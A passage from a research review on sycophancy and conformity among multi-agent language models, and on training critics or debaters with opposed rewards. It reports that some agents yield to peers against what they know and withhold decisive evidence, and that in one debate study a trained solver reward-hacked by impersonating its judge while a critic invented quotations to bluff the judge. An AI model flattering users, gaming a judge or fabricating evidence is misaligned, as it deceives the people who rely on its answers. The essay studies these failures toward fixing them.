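| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 89 | 62 | 85 | 43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 73 | 77 | 22 | 29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 36 | 43 | 24 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 71 | 60 | 3 | 25 |

Hiding the first answer raised yielding from 8% to 89% in Qwen3.5-4B, the smaller Qwen model. The other two non-Llama models also yielded more, while Llama yielded less. These comparisons were exploratory, but the difference for Qwen3.5-4B is far too large to be chance.

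The trace may not mean that the model still disagrees. A person who mistakenly came to believe that the answer was Rome would still think of Spain on reading "Sagrada Familia". The trace also appeared when the model couldn't see its first answer, so a model can work out Spain again from the question. Ni and Zou therefore don't claim that the model believes the answer it abandoned. Models that gave in also had traces of Italy, the country where their peers' answer is located, although this effect was negligible in Llama.

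An intervention gives better evidence. After models had given in, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity back toward the original country. This made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B. Pushing toward an unrelated country did this in 8–9% of trials. The abandoned answer could therefore sometimes be recovered in the two Qwen models, although the researchers chose the most effective strength of push after seeing the results. The intervention had no useful effect in Gemma or Llama.

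A missing trace doesn't show that a model has changed its mind either. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed, the trace almost vanished in three of the models. The researchers also tried to identify the model's own answer, which was a multiple-choice letter. They tested their method on 1,000 cases where they knew this letter differed from the one the model had to report, and it never ranked the model's own letter first.

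Ni and Zou tried counting the models' internal answers instead of their stated ones in free debates between three copies of each model. After one round of debate, this did not improve accuracy in any of the four models. The most common stated answer was right on 71–81% of questions, depending on the model, and the most common internal answer on 69–79%.

Internal votes did much better in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, where stated accuracy fell to 30% and then rose to 44%, while internal accuracy stayed at 66–69%. But this model wasn't giving in to its peers. Of 648 agents that were right after the first round, 414 switched to an answer no peer had given, and only 2 adopted a peer's answer. The researchers couldn't explain the drop.

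### Private answers that are worse than public ones

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that agents under pressure more often said the truth while privately believing something false than said something false while privately keeping the truth. They had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, with zero, one or three of the agents arguing for the same plausible false answer. After each round, they asked every other agent the question in a separate call that its peers couldn't see. They tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b.

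Without an adversary, only 0.6% of agents privately gave the false answer at the end. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. Across all rounds with three adversaries, agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In one discussion about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, an agent privately gave the adversaries' answer, Orchies, but in the chat it only asked why so many others had encountered Amsterdam, the correct answer.

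Part of this gap comes from the format, because agents had to answer the private question but didn't have to give an answer in the chat. They were also told to use both their knowledge and the discussion when answering privately, so some may have just reported the group's view. Huang and colleagues checked this by asking the same agents for their own view. The share giving the false answer at the end fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. This suggests most of these agents had been persuaded, at least in the sense that they would now give the false answer to anyone who asked.

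Agents that still gave the true answer in private almost never endorsed the false one, but they openly rejected it in only 61.9% of their turns. In the rest, they mostly hedged or ignored it.

Publicly rejecting a false claim may also help an agent keep the true answer. Among agents that held the true answer before a round and saw the false claim, 2.3% held the false answer afterwards if they had publicly rejected it, compared with 39.7% if they had endorsed it. Earlier speakers in the same round may have persuaded some of the agents that endorsed it, but the gap remained among agents that spoke first (1.8% against 27.8%). This doesn't show that objecting protected them, since an agent that is already wavering is less likely to object.

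Knowing the right answer did little to keep models from ending up with the false one. On one set of questions, Tencent's Hy3-preview and gpt-oss-120b each knew 85% of the facts before the discussion. With three adversaries, Hy3-preview ended up with the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and gpt-oss-120b on 80%.

### When silence prevents recovery

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model how much silence a group can afford. Suppose almost every agent is wrong and a few are right. In each round, an agent with the right answer faces a wrong majority, and one of two things happens:

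- With probability *c*, it withholds its view and states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer as its own with probability *a*.
- Otherwise, it states its own view. Visible disagreement makes agents reconsider, and *γ* is the net rate at which this moves them toward the right answer.

The number of agents with the right answer is therefore multiplied in each round by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

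This is greater than 1, so that the minority grows, only if *c* is below the critical rate

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the critical rate for withholding dissent is 55%. The correct minority grows by 16% in the first rounds if agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, but shrinks by 17% a round if they withhold it 70% of the time. Raising *a* to 0.9 lowers the critical rate to 40%, because withholding dissent reduces the minority more when agents come to accept what they say.

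The important assumption is that *γ* is positive, meaning that disagreement tends to lead agents toward the truth. In the model of Choi and colleagues, where agents only count answers, disagreement has no such tendency, so open dissent would not help the group on average.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the theory with nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the much older GPT-4o-mini. Five agents, all copies of the same model, acted as a hiring panel in a hidden profile task with two candidates. A shared briefing favored the weaker candidate, but the agents' private notes together favored the stronger one. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation, could reveal one note, and gave a private recommendation in a separate call.

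Agents withheld their private views less often when told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement, and more often when told that the team valued cohesion. The further a group's estimated withholding rate was above the critical rate, the less the group gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared in two of three other benchmarks and was unclear in the third.

The estimate of withholding is questionable, however, because it counts every case in which an agent states the majority's answer after privately disagreeing in the previous round, even if new evidence has changed its mind since. In reasoning models, the private answer had usually changed along with the public one, so much of the estimated withholding may be persuasion.

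The researchers also tested this more directly by having the program replace each agent's public recommendation. Publishing the majority's answer in place of the agent's own nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Publishing the agent's private answer increased the gain for GPT-4o-mini but not for GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Ling-3.0-flash, whose public and private answers already matched. This is the best evidence on whether newer models publicly agree with peers while privately giving a different answer, and it suggests that they often don't, at least on a task with no strong social pressure.

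In those groups, reasoning models instead tended to reveal notes that supported their own choice and withhold notes that would have pointed the group to the right one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, revealed more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. Turning reasoning off, or down as far as possible, increased the gain from discussion in all six models where the researchers tried it. An agent can therefore state its opinion openly and still withhold facts that would change the other agents' opinions.

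### What counts as a private view

In these experiments, "private" can mean an answer to a neutral question, an answer that peers can't see, or a trace inside the model. A model can have any one of these without the others. None of them proves belief, though an answer that holds up when the question is repeated and reworded, as in Carro and colleagues' test of AI debaters, is at least stable.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) aimed to reproduce pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but go along with it because they think they are alone. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a ban on gas leaf blowers. Their private views came from the prompts, which gave reasons to oppose the policy to 16 agents and reasons to support it to the other 4. Depending on which of eight models played the agents, 64–94% of the opponents did not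 oppose the policy publicly.

The original prompt strongly encouraged this result, since it told opponents that others seemed to support the policy and that they should try to fit in. Conformity rates were still 52–92% after both lines were removed. But the prompt presumably still described the objection as a "private belief", which a model could read as an instruction not to share it. The scoring also counted neutral statements as conforming. The simulations show that models often keep an assigned opinion to themselves, which is weak evidence about what they do with their own opinions.

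Models may also give up assigned beliefs more easily than people give up real ones. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent stood in for one person and started from that person's answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Only 34.6% of agents in chat mode and 17.1% in reasoning mode still had their assigned answer at the end.

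Hiding the agents' messages from each other reduced full agreement from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. The reasoning agents mostly reached the same answer on their own. Too much agreement therefore isn't always a sign of hidden dissent, and these agents may have had little disagreement to voice. On a version of the puzzle with ordinary words such as "maple" and "candle" in place of the usual letters and numbers, 74% of all reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

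An agent's written reasons aren't a reliable guide to its private view either. Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model debate, then stopped agents right after they had read their peers' messages and made them choose an answer. Of the agents that later changed their answers, 49–65% already chose the new one at that point, before writing any reasoning of their own. The rate was 13–35% among agents that changed their answers while reconsidering alone. So the reasoning an agent writes after reading a peer's message often justifies a choice it has already made.

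Sometimes agreement is superficial. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, friendly instructions made agents agree more, but an agent's first and last answers were the same in 92–97% of comparisons. A program that counted polite replies as votes would have found a consensus that the agents' answers didn't support.

### Recovering disagreement that goes unsaid

The simplest remedy is to record each agent's answer before it sees anyone else's view. This avoids having to decide later whether an agent was persuaded or just went along. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, only 0.2% of agents gave the false answer before the discussion began. A program can then take a vote using the recorded answers, and voting often does as well as debate.

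Agents should answer a neutral version of the question before they see the user's opinion, to protect against sycophancy toward the user. In the discussions run by Kasprova and colleagues, even the first round came after the user's claim. A vote on the neutral answers would be a good baseline for their labels, and it wouldn't require knowing which models are sycophantic.

Private ballots after a discussion are less promising. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents facing persistent adversaries gave the false answer in private more often than they endorsed it in the chat. Mansuri and colleagues showed peers each agent's private answer during the discussion, which increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini. A ballot helps when an agent disagrees but doesn't say so, not when it has already been talked out of the right answer.

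Keeping an agent's first answer in view seems more useful and takes almost no extra effort. In three of the four models Ni and Zou tested, agents gave in least when they could see their earlier answers. Answering first wasn't enough by itself, since Qwen3.5-4B gave in more often when its first answer was hidden (89%) than when it had never answered (62%). The agents in *Too Polite to Disagree* never saw their own previous verdicts, which may be one reason they drifted toward the user's view.

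Models give extra weight to text labeled as their own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two messages, so that a peer's answer and reasoning appeared to be the agent's own previous response. This multiplied the odds of choosing that answer over the agent's real one by about 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. Because the preference depends on authorship rather than accuracy, a visible first answer should also make an agent more likely to repeat its mistakes. Ni and Zou couldn't have observed this, because they used only questions that the model had answered correctly.

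Reminders of the assigned answer didn't help in Shao's simulations. An instruction to stay in role reduced full agreement in chat mode from 98.7% to 81.7%, but repeating the assigned answer at every turn raised it to 86%. Perhaps a reminder works better when the model chose the answer itself, but this is only a guess, because the tasks and models differ too.

Another option is to leave the discussion unchanged and report the minority view to whoever reads the result, since a unanimous answer can hide earlier disagreement. When Batra and colleagues' groups started with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, they chose the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02–1.07 independent voters on questions where they had first disagreed, compared with 1.7–2.1 for agents that reconsidered alone. Debate also made unanimous wrong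 answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common. The original 2–1 vote and the dissenter's reason would inform a user better than "3 out of 3 agree."

In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a single assistant should say where reasonable people disagree on contested questions of value, and should change its position only for a reason it can name. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move toward the user's view, and scored poorly on whether they did so for good reasons. If the model's first answer were saved, the user could compare it with the later one and look for the argument that led to the change.

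How a minority view is reported may matter as much as whether it is reported. In one part of YS's simulations, an agent told the others either that several people privately shared its concerns or that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposed. With GPT-4o, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 64% of scenarios after the vague remark, but in only 25% after the poll. With Kimi-K2.7, neither message ever raised opposition that much. The agents' only evidence of the poll was one speaker's claim, so a program that published actual ballots might be more convincing. People can also ignore minority reports. In the experiment by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, some senior participants ignored the junior members' objections when an AI relayed them.

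## Agents trained toward different objectives

Recovering an unspoken disagreement helps only if some agent disagrees. If training rewarded a model for pleasing people, all its copies may approve of the same bad plan. Training one agent toward a different objective might prevent this. Training calculates a numerical reward for each output and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. An incentive stated in a prompt, like the one Wynn and colleagues tried, does not change the weights.

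### Three rewards for one flattering answer

Suppose a user asks an AI agent whether a business plan is sound, but the plan's sales forecast counts every customer twice. The agent can praise the plan or point out the mistake.

If the helper's reward is 1 when the user approves and 0 otherwise, and users approve of praise 90% of the time but of the correction 60%, training will favor praise.

Now add a critic that gets 1 for identifying a real error, −*c* for a false objection and 0 for staying silent. If the helper's answer is wrong with probability *p*, and the critic can find the error when there is one, objecting has an expected reward of

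*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is positive when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, the critic should object when an error is more than 50% likely, and with *c* = 3, when it is more than 75% likely. Either critic would object to the praise if it noticed the double counting, and would usually not object to a good answer.

A debater rewarded for defeating the helper gets 1 − *r*, where *r* is the probability that a judge accepts the helper's answer. Pointing out the double counting in the plan might lower *r* from 0.9 to 0.2, which gives the debater 0.8. But if a made-up claim that the plan is illegal would lower *r* to 0.1, training will favor that claim. Training also rewards attacks on good answers, since lowering *r* from 0.95 to 0.85 triples the debater's reward.

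If false objections carry no penalty (*c* = 0), objecting is never worse for the critic than silence. The critic will then object to everything, so its objections, like a devil's advocate's, will no longer be evidence of an error. It still has a reason to look for real errors, though. A critic that gets 1 for any objection at all has no such reason, and the easiest way for it to earn its reward is to repeat one vague complaint about every answer.

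### Debaters trained by self-play

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was an early success with trained debaters. Two copies of Llama-3-8B argued about short stories, one defending the right answer to a question and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could see only the passages of the story the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side. Both models are very weak by the standards of late 2026.

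The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned from example debates. Training consultants did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves.

Most of the benefit of debate came from presenting the judge with arguments for both answers, and rebuttals added little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debates, 75% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% with a single consultant.

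These debaters defended assigned sides, so training taught them how to argue for a position without making it their own. The researchers treated sycophancy as a fault in the judge, because the original GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time although the consultant was right only half the time. They retrained the judge to correct this before the main experiment, which didn't measure whether debate reduces sycophancy.

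### A critic rewarded for defeating the solver

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a solver, Alice, and a critic, Bob, together on hard math problems. Both were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different role prompts. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read Alice's solution and Bob's critique and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes that the answer was right, *r*, and Bob's was 1 − *r*.

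In the baseline, Alice trained with the judge but without Bob. This resembles training a helper on user approval, and it failed in a similar way, as Alice's reward rose while its accuracy fell. Alice learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments impersonating the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained some impersonation.

Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob present, compared with 72.6% in the baseline, and then mostly held steady. Training Alice directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. But some of the stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only half of each batch trained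 Alice's solutions.

Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws. In another, they told it to present the strongest evidence against Alice. With both prompts, Bob ended up pointing out skipped steps and quibbling about the wording of problems. Training also largely overrode the prompt when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, bringing its peak accuracy back to about the usual level.

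This is good evidence that a trained objective can override a persona. It also means the reward turned an honest critic into something close to a devil's advocate. Bob's objections were still useful because the judge could check them against the mathematics.

Bob's behavior got worse when the researchers weakened the judge's ability to check arguments by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob learned to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, although Alice also turned to capital letters and accusations.

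Even with the normal judge, Bob won on almost every problem in early tests by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited how long the critiques could be. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells et al. (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

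Kenton and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, which they list as a topic for future work. A judge can work out the answer to a math problem, but may find it much harder to tell a persuasive objection from a sound one when assessing a business plan or a personal dilemma.

### Critics rewarded for being right

The obvious remedy is to reward critics for accuracy instead of winning. Kenton and colleagues tried two versions of this, using known answers and a fixed set of Alice's solutions. Bob learned to classify the solutions accurately as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the true verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

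Bob could therefore recognize errors but had trouble convincing the judge that they were errors. A critic of a sycophantic helper could have the same trouble with a user who likes the helper's answer. This kind of training also requires an answer key, but people most need a critic for questions that don't have one.

Other work suggests why critics need a penalty for false objections. Elasky and colleagues cite studies by Saunders et al. (2022) and McAleese et al. (2024) in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Elasky and colleagues' own untrained critics rarely invented problems. In the three pairings where a critic helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. So a capable critic may not need adversarial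 training to be useful.

Prover-verifier training changes the helper instead. In the version by Kirchner et al. (2024), which Elasky and colleagues also describe, a prover model learns to write solutions that a smaller verifier model can evaluate. The aim is reasoning that is easy to follow, though such reasoning can still reach a false conclusion. This training doesn't create a dissenter, but it might reduce sycophancy indirectly, because faults in praise are easier to find when the praise comes with reasons the user can check.

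*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) compared six ways of training the same base model, Llama-3-8B, to interrupt group discussions with questions that make members reconsider. The goal was to help the group rather than to object for the sake of objecting. Most of the methods used training data that paired better and worse interruptions, which GPT-4o had scored from 1 to 10 for how much they helped the group.

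The trained models then joined groups of GPT-4o-mini agents solving the card puzzle that Shao used in simulated discussions. Accuracy was 48.5% with the best method, which also trained the model to recognize when members held contradictory beliefs. With the other five methods, it was 35–42%. The method that made members change their answers most often produced the smallest improvement over their initial answers.

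These results are less certain than the paper's standard errors of about one percentage point imply, because errors that small would require roughly 2,500 independent observations and there were only 50 discussions. Four of the six models also did better when the other agents were told to acknowledge their interruptions but not act on them, so it is unclear how the interruptions helped. Nath and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, and their comparison didn't include an untrained Llama prompted to interrupt.

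### Settling a disagreement instead of winning it

A study from July 2026 questions whether disagreeing agents should be opponents at all. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave models a different goal in their prompts, without any training. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, on 620 expert-level questions where the two models gave different answers and one was right. In ordinary debate, each model had to keep defending its first answer. The alternative, disagreement resolution, worked like this:

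1. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning.
2. It lists the points of conflict and decides who has the stronger argument on each.
3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and explains why.
4. The discussion ends when the models agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then judges the result.

The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right 20% of the time without help, 49.2% with debate, 57.0% when they read separate arguments from the two models, and 62.1% with disagreement resolution. In every case the disagreement began as authentic, but the debate format turned it into an assigned one by requiring each model to defend its answer even after being given a good reason to drop it.

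The judges contributed very little to the last of these results. In the cases the paper reports, GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers that the models agreed on. Accuracy is therefore approximately

*P*(both right) + *q* × *P*(still disagree),

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a disagreement. In debate the models always still disagree, so accuracy is just *q*. Suppose that disagreement resolution ends with both models right in 60% of cases, both wrong in 38% and still disagreeing in 2%. A judge with *q* = 0.5 gets 61% right instead of 50%, but a judge with *q* = 0.7 would do better with debate. The results fit this. With GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest judges and about 3 points behind for stronger ones.

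Always following the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution, but you would have to know which model was better. On questions selected so that each model was right about half the time, disagreement resolution averaged 59% across its 12 settings, so the discussions did help. The drawback is that more than a third of the original discussions seem to have ended with both models agreeing on a wrong answer, and a judge that accepts every consensus can't catch those errors.

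Jiang and colleagues also used prompts to vary sycophancy. The judge answered 84 to 86 of 126 science questions correctly whether one of the models had a sycophantic prompt, an anti-sycophantic prompt or neither. This comparison doesn't test deference alone, because the sycophantic prompt told the model both to validate the other model and to maximize the chance that the other model would adopt its position. The study measured accuracy but not how sycophantic the models became.

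### Training models to find disagreement

Opposed rewards can also help find the training faults that make an assistant sycophantic. Developers often train assistants using a preference model, which predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. If this model overrates flattery, the assistant learns to flatter.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, October 2026) describes training two small language models to search for errors in preference models. One model, the Leader, writes a reply, and the other, the Follower, reads it and writes an alternative. Five preference models then estimate the probability that a person would prefer the Leader's reply. The Follower's reward is the variance of the five estimates, and the Leader's is the negative of that variance. People could then label the comparisons on which the preference models disagree most.

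Disagreement among the five models was a reasonable sign of error, as measured against another language model's judgments in place of human preferences. The five models' average matched those judgments on 92.0% of the comparisons with the least disagreement and 59.4% of those with the most.

After training, 9.6% of the pair's comparisons both strongly divided the preference models and exposed an error, up from 4.4% with untrained models. But the trained pair exposed errors less often, both overall (19.4% of comparisons against 34.3%) and when the preference models strongly disagreed (29.7% against about 44%). If human labels are the main expense, it would be cheaper to generate more comparisons with the untrained pair and label the ones that strongly divide the preference models. Training helps mainly if generating comparisons is expensive, or if the errors the trained pair finds are more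 important.

This method would also miss a bias that all the preference models share. Suppose people would prefer an honest reply to a flattering one 80% of the time, but all five models give the flattering reply a 90% chance of winning. The variance is zero, so the Follower gets no reward for exposing the error. If only three models gave 90% and the other two gave the correct 20%, the variance would be 0.12 and the Follower would have a strong incentive to write that comparison. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the models may agree on an incorrect preference. Flattery seems a likely case, since preference models learn from people who often like it. The main results include no measure of sycophancy.

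### The case for opposed agents

*Against Homogeneous Consensus*, a position paper, argues that science needs different models that keep opposing one another. It proposes a Challenger that tries to refute a consensus-seeking Proposer. In an illustrative simulation about the causes of Alzheimer's disease, this pairing raised the hypothesis that infection plays a role, which consensus-seeking agents ignored. One simulation can't show that the method finds true hypotheses more often than false ones.

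Sycophancy comes partly from training rewards, so copies of a sycophantic helper will tend to share it, even if one of them is prompted to object. A critic trained on accuracy is not rewarded for pleasing the user, so its errors should be less correlated with the helper's on questions where flattery would earn the helper a reward.

The critic can also change what the helper learns. In the business plan example, praise earned the helper 0.9 and the correction earned 0.6. Suppose that a critic exposes the double counting 70% of the time, and that users then approve of the praise only 30% of the time. Praise now earns

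0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48,

so training will favor the correction. The helper becomes more honest and will presumably stay that way when the critic is absent. No amount of voting among finished models can do this. The Alice that trained with Bob didn't end up impersonating the judge, as the baseline Alice did, which is encouraging evidence that the mechanism works.

I find this argument fairly convincing for errors that come from rewards, but it doesn't apply to errors that come from what the models know. Suppose a helper gives 30 wrong answers out of 100, and 18 are flattery while 12 repeat a myth that both models learned from the same text. A critic that catches 80% of the flattery and none of the myths would leave about 16 wrong answers. Opposed rewards might not remove all the flattery either. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models conform to their peers before any training on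 human feedback, so a critic built on the same base model might start with the same tendency.

A more serious objection is that if the critic's reward depends on what a judge or user believes, training selects for whatever persuades them, which can include fabricated evidence such as Bob's invented quotations. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the same concern, that on hard-to-verify questions models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. That work approximated training by generating several arguments and keeping the most successful one. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic in this way added little.

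Training agents with opposed rewards looks most promising where someone can easily check their objections, as in mathematics and programming. But sycophancy is often worst where objections are hard to check, as in advice about relationships. A critic rewarded for winning over the user might learn to flatter the user more skilfully than the helper does.

### The missing comparison

A brief search found no experiment that compares how trained objectives and prompted disagreement affect sycophancy in the same base model. The search was too limited to show that none exists.

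The preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues come fairly close. Critics that hadn't trained alongside Alice gave results similar to or worse than using no critic, and they conclude that training the two together is essential. But the tests measured success at math, not sycophancy, and the untrained critics may have been different models from Bob. Nath and colleagues kept the base model the same but didn't test the prompted version. Yao and colleagues varied sycophancy directly, but only through prompts.

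A direct test would make four critics from one model. Two would only be prompted, one to object to everything and one to object only to real errors. The other two would be trained, one to defeat the helper and one to be right, with a penalty for false objections. Each critic would read the same helper's replies to users who press a mistaken view over several messages.

The users should be right in half of the conversations, because if they were always wrong, a critic that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Researchers should also test the helper alone afterwards, since a critic that improves the helper's training could be more useful than one that has to correct every answer.
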